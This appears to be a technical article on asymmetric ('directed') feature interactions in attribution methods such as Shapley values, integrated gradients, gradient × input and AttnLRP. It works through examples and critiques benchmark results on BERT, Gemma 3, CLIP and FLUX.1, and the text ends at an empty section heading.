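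Sampling error is one possible cause of the gap. Lu and colleagues estimate each value from random orders of the words, and for this sentence they replaced the removed words with random ones. Their main tests used 500 samples. Each sample is a second difference of probabilities, so it lies between −2 and 2. If they sampled each direction separately, 500 times, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of 0.028 if the individual samples had a standard deviation of about 0.56. That is high, but possible for a confident classifier whose probabilities jump between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

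This calculation shows only that sampling error could be large enough to explain the gap. A mistake in the implementation could also produce unequal values. One can test for this by reusing the same samples for both directions, with the positions of i and j swapped in each order. If the code follows the formula, every pair of samples will match exactly and the gap will disappear.

The estimates also differ in sign from the symmetric Shapley interaction index, which is −0.0359 for "not" and "buy". Both measures average the same second differences, but the asymmetric Shapley interaction value gives more weight to those with many other words present. The opposite signs could therefore mean that the interaction depends on the rest of the sentence, or that at least one estimate is poor.

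### Tests on reviews

Lu and colleagues compared their measure with five others on 1,000 film reviews from SST-2 and 100 business reviews from Yelp-2. They used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. For each method that scores pairs, they ranked the words with PageRank. They then deleted the top 20% of words and recorded the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. The ranges below cover four ways of filling gaps when calculating the measure.

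| Model and dataset | Asymmetric Shapley interaction value | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.148 to 0.193 | 0.106 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.166 to 0.429 | 0.126 |
| BERT, Yelp-2 | 0.111 to 0.121 | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp-2 | 0.061 to 0.153 | 0.055 |

The measure performed best in all four settings, so it seems to find influential words. But its exact values are symmetric, so a real asymmetry in the formula can't explain this result. The method of filling gaps greatly affects the results: changing it alone moves the score for RoBERTa on SST-2 from 0.166 to 0.429. The comparison also leaves out ordinary Shapley values, which did as well as Bivariate Shapley in Masoomi and colleagues' tests.

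One could test whether the unequal values help by replacing the two values for each pair with their average and ranking the words again. If the new ranking identifies influential words as well as the original, the difference between directions did not improve the ranking.

### A later definition with a built-in asymmetry

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives a new definition that really can differ between directions. It starts with the second difference of the logarithm of the predicted probability, averaged equally over all sets of other features. Call this average C_ij, which is the same as C_ji. The definition then subtracts M_j, the average interaction between j and groups of other features:

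$$L_{j\to i} = C_{ij} - M_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{j\to i} - L_{i\to j} = M_i - M_j.$$

The difference between directions depends only on how strongly each feature interacts on average. Suppose a model has three features, and its log probability contains only one interaction, of size 2, between features 1 and 2. Then M_1 is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1, and M_3 is 0. Features 1 and 3 don't interact, but the value for 1 → 3 is 0 − 1 = −1, while the value for 3 → 1 is 0 − 0 = 0.

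Lu uses the definition to study a different problem: the words used to fill gaps can carry their own sentiment. In "plot is fun but vague", replacing "plot" with "script" raised the probability of a negative label from 0.71 to 0.82. Lu therefore gives more weight to replacement words for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The experiments support this weighting but don't test the directed values. The new definition also doesn't explain the unequal values from 2023, because those came from a different formula.

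## Why gradient-based scores give unequal influences

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, two features can change each other's scores by different amounts. In the running example, x1 + x1·x2² at (3, 2) with a baseline of zeros, the influences under integrated gradients are 4 for 2 → 1 and 8 for 1 → 2. Under gradient × input, masking x2 lowers x1's score from 15 to 3, and masking x1 lowers x2's score from 24 to 0, so the influences are 12 for 2 → 1 and 24 for 1 → 2.

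| Method | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | I/2 = 6 | I/2 = 6 | I = 12 |
| Integrated gradients | I/3 = 4 | 2I/3 = 8 | I = 12 |
| Gradient × input | I = 12 | 2I = 24 | 3I = 36 |

The pure interaction I is the same 12 points in all three rows. The direction depends on which slopes each method uses, although Baniecki and colleagues, who derive these fractions of I, write that their framework exposes the "inherent directionality" of feature interactions. The role of the slopes is easy to see in a drawing of the space between the baseline and the input.

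### The interaction as a sum over a rectangle

With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the baseline (0, 0) is the bottom left corner of a rectangle and the input (3, 2) is the top right corner. The other two corners are the masked inputs (3, 0), where only feature 1 is present, and (0, 2), where only feature 2 is present. The Shapley value uses only the predictions at these four corners. Gradient-based methods also use slopes, so their scores can depend on how the model behaves in the rest of the rectangle.

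Let f12 be the mixed partial derivative, the rate at which the slope in feature 1 changes as x2 rises. Adding it up over the whole rectangle gives the pure interaction:

$$I = \int_{b_1}^{x_1}\!\!\int_{b_2}^{x_2} f_{12}(s,t)\,dt\,ds.$$

To see why, take one thin vertical strip of the rectangle. Adding up f12 from the bottom of the strip to the top gives the slope in feature 1 at the top edge minus the slope at the bottom edge. Adding up these differences from left to right gives the rise in the prediction along the top edge minus the rise along the bottom edge. In the running example, the prediction rises from 0 to 15 along the top and from 0 to 3 along the bottom, so the difference is 12.

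Here f12 is 2·x2, which is 0 at the bottom edge and 4 at the top. Its average over the rectangle is 2 and the area is 6, so their product is again 12. The x1 term alone contributes nothing because its slope is 1 everywhere.

### Cutting the rectangle with a path

A path method follows a route from the bottom left corner to the top right corner that never moves left or down. Feature 1's score adds up the slope in feature 1 over all the small movements to the right. If we mask feature 2, the route has to run along the bottom edge, because x2 can't leave its baseline value. For each small movement to the right, we now use the slope at the bottom edge instead of the slope on the path directly above it. The difference between these slopes is f12 added up over the strip between the edge and the path. All the strips together fill the region below the path, so

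$$\phi_{2\to 1} = \iint_{\text{below the path}} f_{12}, \qquad \phi_{1\to 2} = \iint_{\text{above the path}} f_{12}.$$

The second formula follows in the same way. Masking feature 1 moves the path to the left edge, and the horizontal strips between that edge and the original path fill the region above the original path. The two regions make up the whole rectangle, so the two influences add up to I for every path method.

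The two influences differ because they add up the same derivative, f12, over different regions. Integrated gradients follows the straight line, which cuts the rectangle into two triangles with an area of 3 each. The average height is 2/3 in the lower triangle and 4/3 in the upper one, so f12 averages 4/3 and 8/3, and the totals are 4 and 8.

Above the line, feature 2 has covered a larger fraction of its distance from the baseline than feature 1. Under integrated gradients, 1 → 2 is therefore the larger influence when more of the interaction arises above the line than below it. In the running example, the interaction is strongest when x2 is high, whatever the value of x1, and most points with high x2 lie above the line.

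Other paths divide the same 12 points differently. A path that changes feature 1 first runs along the bottom edge and then up the right edge. The whole rectangle lies above it, so 1 → 2 is 12 and 2 → 1 is 0. Changing feature 2 first swaps the two influences. The Shapley value averages the scores from the two edge paths, so both influences are 6. They would be equal however the interaction was spread over the rectangle.

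A curved path can also produce equal influences. For this function, the path x2 = 2√(x1/3), which climbs steeply and then flattens out, leaves exactly 6 points of the interaction below it and 6 above. We could split the 12 points in any proportion by changing how the path bends.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify choosing the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features the same score whenever swapping them never changes the model's output and they have the same baseline value and the same input value. Under integrated gradients, two such features also influence each other's scores equally, because their scores are the same when both are present and when each is present alone.

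The guarantee doesn't cover interchangeable features with different input values. Sundararajan and Najmi consider (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, where integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36 and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Each feature alone scores 125 and 1, respectively. Subtracting these from the joint scores gives influences of 55 for 2 → 1 and 35 for 1 → 2 under integrated gradients, compared with 45 in each direction under the Shapley value. The model treats the two features identically, so the difference between 55 and 35 comes entirely from the input.

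Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients scores "a bit more principled" here because 180 and 36 are in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. They also note that the straight line from a black image passes through dimmer versions of the picture, while the Shapley value uses unrealistic mixtures of black and real pixels. The second advantage mostly disappears when we measure directed influences, because masking one feature at a time creates the same mixtures.

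### Splitting features into small pieces

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are closely related, even though they use different paths. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change from baseline to input into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate feature. The Shapley values of these small features average over many staircase paths through the rectangle. As m grows, most of these paths get closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the sum of each original feature's step scores approaches its integrated gradients score.

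This construction explains why feature 2 gets two thirds of x1·x2². The product contains x1 once and x2 twice, so splitting the features into pieces turns it into a sum of small products, most of which contain one piece of feature 1 and two different pieces of feature 2. The Shapley value gives each piece a third of such a product, so feature 2 gets two thirds. The remaining products use the same piece of feature 2 twice. They contain only two distinct pieces, so each feature gets half, but they make up just 1/m of the total. Feature 1 therefore gets 4 + 2/m of the 12 points.

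| Pieces per feature | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 4 | 8 |

The proof of equal influences still applies to any two of the pieces. But it only covers removing one piece at a time, and masking feature 2 removes all of its pieces at once.

### Synergy functions and the exponent rule

Individual effects drop out of f12, so the influences between two features depend only on the part of the model that involves both. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this part a synergy function. For a pair, it is the pure interaction as a function of the input.

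They prove that any model splits into synergy functions in exactly one way. Each synergy function belongs to a group of features, varies only with those features, and is zero whenever one of them is at its baseline. One of their examples is a model made up of a constant and multiples of x1², sin x2 and x1·x2². With a baseline of zeros, each term is a synergy function. The constant belongs to the empty set, the x1² and sin x2 terms to single features, and the x1·x2² term to the pair.

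In a two-feature model, the two directed influences under integrated gradients are the integrated gradients scores of this synergy function. The Shapley value depends only on the function's value at the input, which is I.

Now take a synergy function that is a product of powers, with exponent p for feature 1 and q for feature 2, each measured from its baseline. We can rescale the rectangle to a square with sides of length 1 and the product to a value of 1. The mixed partial derivative is then pq·s^(p−1)·t^(q−1), and the part below the diagonal is

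$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^s pq\,s^{p-1}t^{q-1}\,dt\,ds = \int_0^1 p\,s^{p+q-1}\,ds = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

So 2 → 1 gets p/(p + q) of the interaction and 1 → 2 gets the remaining q/(p + q). The feature with the larger exponent receives the larger influence. In x1·x2², for example, feature 1 changes feature 2's score twice as much as feature 2 changes feature 1's.

The two influences are equal when the exponents are equal, as in x1·x2 and x1²·x2². They are also equal for any smooth function of x1·x2, such as e^(x1·x2), when the baseline is zero. For a sum of products, we add the influences from each term, and imbalances in opposite directions can cancel. The cube (x1 + x2)³ contains the terms 3x1²·x2 and 3x1·x2², which equal 75 and 15 at (5, 1). The influence 2 → 1 is therefore (2/3)·75 + (1/3)·15 = 55, as before. If x1 and x2 were equal, the two terms would be equal and the influences would match.

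The same rule covers analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series, a possibly infinite sum of such products. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn count networks built from sigmoid or swish activation functions as analytic. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method that follows the exponent rule and meets two other conditions: adding or rescaling models must add or rescale the scores, and the scores of a function's Taylor approximations must approach the function's own score.

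For example, x1·(e^(x2) − 1) expands into x1·x2 + x1·x2²/2 + x1·x2³/6 and so on. Feature 2 has the larger exponent in every term except the first. At (1, 1), the influence 1 → 2 is 1 and the influence 2 → 1 is e − 2, or about 0.72.

### Three features and Sum of Powers

With three features, the metagame also divides each feature's score between the other two. For x1·x2²·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the exponents are 1, 2 and 1, so the integrated gradients scores are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Masking either of the other two features reduces a feature's score to zero, so those two split it equally, as they did for x1·x2·x3.

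| Score being explained | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | – | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Feature 2 | 1/4 | – | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Feature 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | – | 1/4 |

Feature 1 influences feature 2 by 1/4, twice as much as feature 2 influences feature 1. But features 2 and 3 influence feature 1 equally, even though the model squares only one of them. Within a single product, the size of an influence depends on the exponent of the feature that receives it, and all the other features in the product influence that feature equally.

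When feature 3 is present, the rectangle for features 1 and 2 needs one adjustment because x3 also changes along the path. For 2 → 1, x3 equals x1, and for 1 → 2, it equals x2. Integrating the mixed partial derivative, 2·x2·x3, then gives 1/4 below the diagonal (2 → 1) and 1/2 above it (1 → 2). These influences add up to 3/4, although the second difference is 1, because the other 1/4 is feature 3's own score. With feature 3 masked, both influences are zero. Averaging the two cases gives the 1/8 and 1/4 in the table.

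Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had already used these directed influences to calculate a symmetric measure, Sum of Powers. Baniecki and colleagues point out that this measure scores a pair of features by adding the meta-attributions of integrated gradients in the two directions.

In the three-feature example, Sum of Powers gives 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 to the pair of features 1 and 2, 3/8 to features 2 and 3, and 1/4 to features 1 and 3. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3. Both measures distribute the whole three-way interaction among the pairs, but Sum of Powers gives more to the pairs that include the squared feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say it is unclear whether dividing products in proportion to their exponents is the best choice. A different rule would generally also change the directed influences.

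### When one input limits the other

Exponents can't explain every asymmetry, because some functions don't have a Taylor series at the baseline. Suppose a model of crop yield outputs min(x1, x2), where x1 and x2 are the yields in tonnes that the water and the fertiliser could each support. At (3, 2), fertiliser limits the yield to 2 tonnes. Neither input produces any yield alone, so the pure interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

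For this function, integrated gradients gives the whole score to the smaller input, so fertiliser gets 2 and water gets 0. Masking water lowers fertiliser's score to 0, while masking fertiliser leaves water's score at 0. Water's influence on fertiliser (1 → 2) is therefore 2, and fertiliser's influence on water (2 → 1) is 0.

In the rectangle, the slopes of this function change only along a crease where x1 equals x2, which runs from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The slope in feature 1 jumps from 0 to 1 as x2 rises past the crease, and adding up this jump along the crease's width of 2 gives the 2 points of interaction. The path to (3, 2) is less steep than the crease, so the whole crease lies above the path and counts towards 1 → 2.

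If we move the input to (2, 2.01), the path becomes slightly steeper than the crease and lies entirely above it. The influence 2 → 1 becomes 2, and 1 → 2 becomes 0. Going from (2, 1.99) to (2, 2.01) raises the predicted yield by only 0.01 tonnes, but it moves all the credit from fertiliser to water and reverses the direction of influence. At exactly (2, 2), the path runs along the crease, where the slopes don't exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note the same problem for max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), where integrated gradients is undefined. At all of our inputs, the Shapley value of each feature is about 1, and so is each feature's influence on the other.

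Sundararajan and colleagues call the smaller input the "critical variable". Giving it all the credit makes sense to a farmer deciding what to buy, because at (3, 2) more fertiliser would raise the yield and more water wouldn't. It makes less sense if credit means what the farmer would lose without an input, since losing either one reduces the yield to zero. The arrow 1 → 2 points from the plentiful input to the scarce one, so it could mislead someone who takes it as a sign that water matters more.

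For min(x1, x2) at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi's own definition gives Shapley values of ½ each, as at (1, 3), but they report 2.5 and −1.5. Each feature scores 0 alone, so the reported values would also be the influences, which seems to contradict the equal influences that the Shapley value gives here.

Creases matter in practice because interactions in a ReLU network arise there. We can measure directed influences in such a network without second derivatives by subtracting one score from another.

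When a crease crosses the path, its interaction splits between the two directions. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has a crease from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With the input at (2, 1), the path from zeros crosses the crease at (2/3, 1/3), so a third of the crease lies below the path and two thirds above. The integrated gradients scores are 4/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2. Alone, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0, so 2 → 1 is 1/3 and 1 → 2 is 2/3. In a large network with many creases, a small change in the input would probably move only a few of them across the path, so sudden reversals like the one near (2, 2) should be less common, though still possible.

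### Gradient × input and the two far edges

Gradient × input doesn't follow a path from the baseline. It multiplies each feature by its slope at the input, which is the top right corner of the rectangle. Masking feature 2 takes us down the right edge to (3, 0), and the slope in feature 1 changes by f12 added up along that edge. Masking feature 1 takes us along the top edge to (0, 2). With a baseline of zeros,

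$$\phi_{2\to 1} = x_1\int_0^{x_2} f_{12}(x_1,t)\,dt, \qquad \phi_{1\to 2} = x_2\int_0^{x_1} f_{12}(s,x_2)\,ds.$$

The first formula treats every column of the rectangle as identical to the right edge. In the running example, 2·x2 adds up to 4 along this edge, and multiplying by the width of 3 gives 12. This matches the pure interaction because 2·x2 is the same in every column. The second formula treats every row as identical to the top edge. There 2·x2 is always 4, so it adds up to 12 along the edge, and multiplying by the height of 2 gives 24. This is too large because 2·x2 is smaller in every other row.

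Each influence takes values from one edge of the rectangle and applies them to the whole rectangle, so the two influences need not add up to I. For x1^p · x2^q, they are p·I and q·I. For x1·x2, both influences equal I, so they add up to 2I.

For a single product, both gradient-based methods give the same ratio between the two influences. For a sum of products, the larger direction can depend on the method, because gradient × input gives extra weight to terms with high exponents. Consider 3x1²·x2 + x1·x2⁵ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives 2 + 1/6 for 2 → 1 and 1 + 5/6 for 1 → 2, so feature 2 has the larger influence. Gradient × input gives 6 + 1 = 7 for 2 → 1 and 3 + 5 = 8 for 1 → 2, so feature 1 has the larger influence. Reports of a difference between directions therefore need to include the attribution method.

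Gradient × input can also miss an interaction completely. At (2, 2), the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 3, and either feature alone gives 1, so the pure interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. But the crease from (1, 0) to (0, 1) doesn't touch the right or top edge of this rectangle, so each feature's gradient × input score is 2 whether or not the other feature is present, and both influences are zero. Integrated gradients gives each feature 1.5, compared with 1 when the feature is alone, so each influence is ½.

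### Small changes and complete removal

If we change features slightly instead of removing them, gradient × input gives equal influences. Feature 1's score is x1 times its slope, so raising x2 by a small percentage changes that score by the same percentage of x1·x2·f12. Raising x1 by that percentage changes feature 2's score by the same amount. In the running example, x1·x2·f12 is 3·2·4 = 24, so a 1% change in either feature changes the other's score by about 0.24.

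The two influences are equal because we raised x1 and x2 by the same percentage. If we raised each by the same tiny amount instead, feature 1's score would change at a rate of x1·f12 = 12 as x2 rises, and feature 2's score would change at a rate of x2·f12 = 8 as x1 rises. These rates would also change if we measured one of the features in different units.

The influences become unequal as the changes get larger. In the next table, we scale down each feature in turn and show how much of the other feature's score remains above the value it has when the scaled feature is masked.

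| Other feature's remaining value | Part of feature 1's score that depends on x2 | Part of feature 2's score that depends on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 24 |
| 99% | 11.76 | 23.76 |
| 50% | 3 | 12 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both scores lose 0.24 in the first step. After that, feature 2's score falls at a steady rate because it is proportional to x1, while feature 1's score falls more and more slowly because it depends on the square of x2. In the rectangle, both changes start at the top right corner, where they use the same value of f12, but one then follows the right edge and the other the top edge.

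Under integrated gradients, the same small percentage change in either feature also has an equal effect on the other's score. A 1% rise in x2 raises the 4 interaction points in feature 1's score by about 2%, or about 0.08 points, and a 1% rise in x1 raises the 8 points in feature 2's score by 1%, which is also 0.08 points. Integrated Hessians is symmetric because it scales all the features down together and adds up these equal small effects at every step. A directed influence instead removes one feature completely while the other keeps its actual value.

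## Tests on trained transformers

The models so far have been formulas short enough to work through by hand. Baniecki and colleagues also computed directed influences on trained transformers, from a tiny network that does sums to the image generator FLUX.1. Their benchmarks show that directed influences can identify the right pairs of features, but none tests whether the larger influence in a pair runs in the right direction.

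### A network that does sums

For language, Baniecki and colleagues use AttnLRP, an attribution method published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024 that adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that feed into that unit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in every layer should add up to the output. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient way to compute them using gradient × input, with modified gradients at the attention layers, normalisation layers and nonlinear functions. Like ordinary gradient × input, AttnLRP can therefore give two features unequal influences on each other's attributions.

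The smallest network has one layer and 760 parameters. It reads an integer from −9 to 9, a plus or minus sign and another integer, and outputs the answer. Baniecki and colleagues also trained it to accept a placeholder for any token and predict the average answer over the tokens that could stand there. Its error was close to zero, even on pairs of integers it hadn't seen in training.

In the main example from Baniecki and colleagues, the network subtracts −5. The minus sign raises the AttnLRP score of "−5" by 2.06, while "−5" lowers the score of the minus sign by 1.62. This can't happen with exact Shapley values, where the two influences are always equal. Baniecki and colleagues use the influence of "−5" on the minus sign to explain why AttnLRP gives the minus sign a negative score of −1.61. Nearly all of that score depends on "−5" being there.

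It's less clear that the opposite signs describe how the network does subtraction. Suppose it has learned the task perfectly, with plus and minus equally common and the integers averaging zero. With the first number masked, there are four predictions:

- neither the minus sign nor "−5" present: 0
- only the minus sign present: 0
- only "−5" present: 0, because adding it and subtracting it cancel out on average
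- both present: 5

The pure interaction is 5, and each token raises the other's Shapley value by 2.5. Restoring the first number adds the same amount to all four predictions, so it changes neither result. The predictions depend equally on both tokens, and each token makes the other's effect more positive. The AttnLRP influences, however, are +2.06 and −1.62, which add up to only 0.44. The predictions contain no such difference, so the opposite signs must come from how AttnLRP handles the network's internal calculations.

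### Word pairs in Gemma 3

Baniecki and colleagues next applied the method to eight versions of Google's Gemma 3 language models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four pairs of interacting tokens in each. One prompt is a question about whether a recipe with honey butter would suit a vegan guest, and in another, a trip is described as "not bad". For each prompt, they averaged the influences over up to 100 tokens of the model's answer.

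They then measured recall, the fraction of marked pairs that rank among the strongest interactions. A pair's score was the larger absolute value of its two influences. This score doesn't show direction, since pairs with influences of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 5 and 5 all score 5. The people who marked the pairs didn't record a direction either, so there was no correct direction to compare against.

The comparison with ordinary AttnLRP scores also favours the directed measure. Baniecki and colleagues add the two tokens' ordinary scores before taking the absolute value, so a pair with scores of 5 and −5 gets 0. They chose this to highlight pairs that single scores miss, but adding the absolute values would have been a tougher baseline.

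The way they rank the pairs may matter even more. With d tokens, they rank each marked pair against all d(d − 1) directed entries, up to the top 15%. If all the scores were random, an ordinary score, which is the same in both directions, would put a marked pair in the top 15% about 15% of the time. If the two directions instead had independent random scores, at least one would be in the top 15% with probability 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%. So if the directed entries are ranked separately, as the description implies, meaningless differences between directions would raise recall.

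One example does rely on direction. In a prompt about a chest scan that shows no pulmonary embolism, Baniecki and colleagues find that "embolism" makes "pulmonary" more important, but that removing "pulmonary" would make "embolism" more important. They don't check this against another attribution method. They estimate the influences by sampling, so sampling error contributes to any difference between directions.

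Baniecki and colleagues call their language experiments "a systematic qualitative showcase of a few prompts". They say a rigorous comparison would need to measure how well the interactions match the model's behaviour, for example by inserting or deleting pairs of tokens and recording how the output changes.

### Matching words to pictures

The strongest numerical results come from vision–language encoders such as CLIP, which rate how well a caption matches an image. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao and Wang, 2025) explains this rating with a heat map over the image. Each small patch gets a score that combines two weights. One uses gradients to estimate whether the patch's internal features raise the rating, and the other reflects how relevant the patch is to the network's attention.

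A single heat map for the whole caption can't show which word goes with which part of the image. Baniecki and colleagues therefore mask words in the caption, recompute the map and use the metagame to calculate each word's influence on each patch. They call the result Meta-Grad-ECLIP.

The test of the method uses a grid of four photographs, for instance of a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, with a caption that names one to four of the objects. The score is the share of the total interaction that falls on correct pairs, such as "koala" and the patches that show the koala. Random guessing scores 0.25. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues proposed this metric in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, along with FIxLIP, a rival method that scores interactions by masking words and patches. Another rival, exCLIP, uses gradients.

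| Method, applied to CLIP | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Meta-Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The jump from 0.25 to 0.84 with four objects is less dramatic than it looks, because a single heat map could hardly have scored anything but 0.25. Suppose the map puts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its weight on the four photographs, and every word gets the same map. The share on the correct photograph then averages 25% across the words, as it would for any other division of the weight. All three single-map methods that Baniecki and colleagues tried on CLIP score exactly 0.25 with four objects.

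With four objects, Meta-Grad-ECLIP beats FIxLIP and falls slightly short of exCLIP. The same is true on MetaCLIP-2, a much larger encoder, where Meta-Grad-ECLIP scores 0.80, FIxLIP 0.75 and exCLIP 0.86. Applying the metagame to attention maps instead of Grad-ECLIP raises the score to 0.90 on CLIP and 0.86 on MetaCLIP-2. Baniecki and colleagues report that FIxLIP and exCLIP take much longer to compute. The other ways of masking words they tried changed their own methods' scores by at most 0.05.

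This is good evidence that a word's influence falls on the right patches. It can't show whether words influence patches more than patches influence words, because Baniecki and colleagues only calculate how words change the patches' scores. They note that one could also mask patches and measure how the words' scores change, but they leave that for others to investigate.

### Concepts in an image generator

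FLUX.1 is a diffusion transformer, which generates images from text by gradually removing noise. Alec Helbling and colleagues developed *ConceptAttention* (2025) to show where concepts such as "cat" or "sky" appear in these images. For each patch of an image, the method measures how well the network's internal representation of the patch matches its representation of each concept. The softmax function then turns these matches into shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for one concept leaves less for the others.

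This competition makes the influences unequal, and we can work out by how much. Softmax gives each concept a positive weight, the exponential of its match, and divides it by the total weight of all the concepts present. Let two concepts have weights w_i and w_j, and let b be the weight of background concepts that are always present. Concept i's share is w_i/(w_i + b) when j is masked and w_i/(w_i + w_j + b) when it is present. Subtracting gives

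$$\phi_{j\to i} = -\frac{w_i\,w_j}{(w_i+b)(w_i+w_j+b)}.$$

Swapping i and j only changes the factor w_i + b to w_j + b, so the heavier concept always has the larger influence on the lighter one. With weights of 8 and 1 and a background of 1, the scores are:

| | Other concept masked | Other concept present | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concept (weight 8) | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 | 8/10 = 0.8 | −0.089 |
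| Weak concept (weight 1) | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/10 = 0.1 | −0.4 |

The strong concept reduces the weak one's share of the patch by 0.4, while the weak concept reduces the strong one's by only 0.089, a ratio of 4.5. The interaction between them is nevertheless symmetric. Together the two concepts take 0.9 of the patch, compared with 0.889 for the strong concept alone and 0.5 for the weak one alone, so their pure interaction is 0.9 − 0.889 − 0.5 = −0.489. Softmax assigns −0.4 of this to the weak concept and −0.089 to the strong one, whereas the Shapley value would divide it equally.

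With two concepts, a reader can also tell from the ordinary scores, such as 0.8 and 0.1, which has the greater influence. The same weights determine the influences when there are more concepts, because Baniecki and colleagues run FLUX.1 only once, with every concept included, and then mask a concept by leaving it out of the softmax. This makes the calculation very fast, but it doesn't undo any effect the concept had on the others inside the network.

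The benchmark for this method is segmentation, labelling the pixels of an image by the object they show. It uses each concept's own score, averaged over different sets of competing concepts, rather than the influences between concepts. Accuracy rose from 0.612 to 0.803 on images with several concepts from the Pascal VOC dataset, and from 0.572 to 0.706 on the MS COCO dataset.

Averaging never changes which of the competing concepts scores highest on a patch, so it can't fully explain these gains. Against any set of competitors, a heavier concept gets a larger share than a lighter one would, so its average is also higher. In the example above, the averages are 0.844 and 0.3, in the same order as before. Averaging may still help concepts outscore the five background labels that are always present, such as "grass" and "sky". The gains may also come from the order of steps, since Baniecki and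 colleagues combine the matches from different layers before applying softmax, while the original method combines them afterwards.

Their measure of accuracy would favour the first possibility. It only counts pixels that belong to one of the listed objects, so labelling grass as a cow doesn't lower the score. A stricter measure, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, does penalise this mistake. It rose by less on Pascal VOC, from 0.476 to 0.553.

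### Designing a test of direction

A test of direction has to score j → i and i → j separately and show that they differ by more than estimation error. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) applies this kind of test to training data. It measures how including one task in a language model's training mixture affects performance on another, in both directions for 28 pairs of tasks. It assumes by default that the two effects are equal, and counts a pair as directional only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. It counts two effects as having opposite signs only if each effect's own interval excludes zero. The influences between "pulmonary" and "embolism" would need to meet the same standard.

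Even a reliable difference between the two influences in a pair may not be useful. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) compares classifiers that use only symmetric measures of a transformer's attention with ones that also use a measure of its asymmetry. For GPT-2, adding the asymmetry measure changed the score by −0.068, 0.000 and +0.010 on three datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Gemma, one could check whether the difference is useful by averaging the two influences in each pair, which removes it, as with Lu and colleagues' word rankings.

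It is harder to find a case where we know the correct direction in advance. The token-pair deletions that Baniecki and colleagues suggest can't provide one, because deleting two tokens has the same effect in either order. A test could instead build the direction into the task. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) does this for a different question, whether transformers learn a mapping from A to B more easily than the reverse. It uses random strings, so the two directions differ only in how fully the input determines the output.

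To test attribution, one could train one network on x1·x2² and another on x1²·x2, using inputs between 0 and 1. With a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 1), both functions equal 1 when neither feature is masked and 0 otherwise. But under integrated gradients, the influences 2 → 1 and 1 → 2 should be 1/3 and 2/3 in the first network, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the second. A third network trained on x1·x2 should give 1/2 in each direction. If the measured influences follow this pattern, they reflect a real difference between the functions that can't be found from predictions on masked inputs.

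Tokens make this more difficult, because there is nothing halfway between a plus and a minus sign. The addition task determines the right answer for every combination of tokens, but two networks could give the same answers and still process the tokens differently. Retraining the 760-parameter network from many random starting points would take little computing power and would show whether the influences of +2.06 and −1.62 keep their signs. If they did, they would reflect something stable about the task, the architecture or AttnLRP. If the signs varied between equally accurate networks, they would reflect how one particular network happened to learn subtraction.

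## What a difference between the two directions says about a model

In the running example, x1 + x1·x2² at (3, 2) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives an influence of 4 for 2 → 1 and 8 for 1 → 2. Both numbers are exact, so the difference isn't due to estimation error. But the larger number for 1 → 2 doesn't establish anything about causes or about what happens inside the model, even though the arrow can suggest that it does.

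### What the definition supports

A directed influence is the change in one feature's attribution score when we mask another feature, or the average of such changes when there are more than two features. This holds for any model and any attribution method because it is how we calculate the influence. For example, masking feature 2 lowers feature 1's integrated gradients score from 7 to 3, an influence of 4, and masking feature 1 lowers feature 2's score from 8 to 0, an influence of 8. We can't work out from these two influences alone how much the prediction changes, which is a fall of 12 when we mask feature 2 and 15 when we mask feature 1.

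For integrated gradients with two features, the difference also shows where the interaction lies. Of the 12 points, 8 arise above the straight line from the baseline to the input and 4 below it. The four predictions on masked inputs don't contain this information. Both figures are net amounts, so positive and negative parts on the same side of the line can cancel. Gradient × input doesn't show where the interaction lies because it ignores the interior of the rectangle.

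### Causes, information and data

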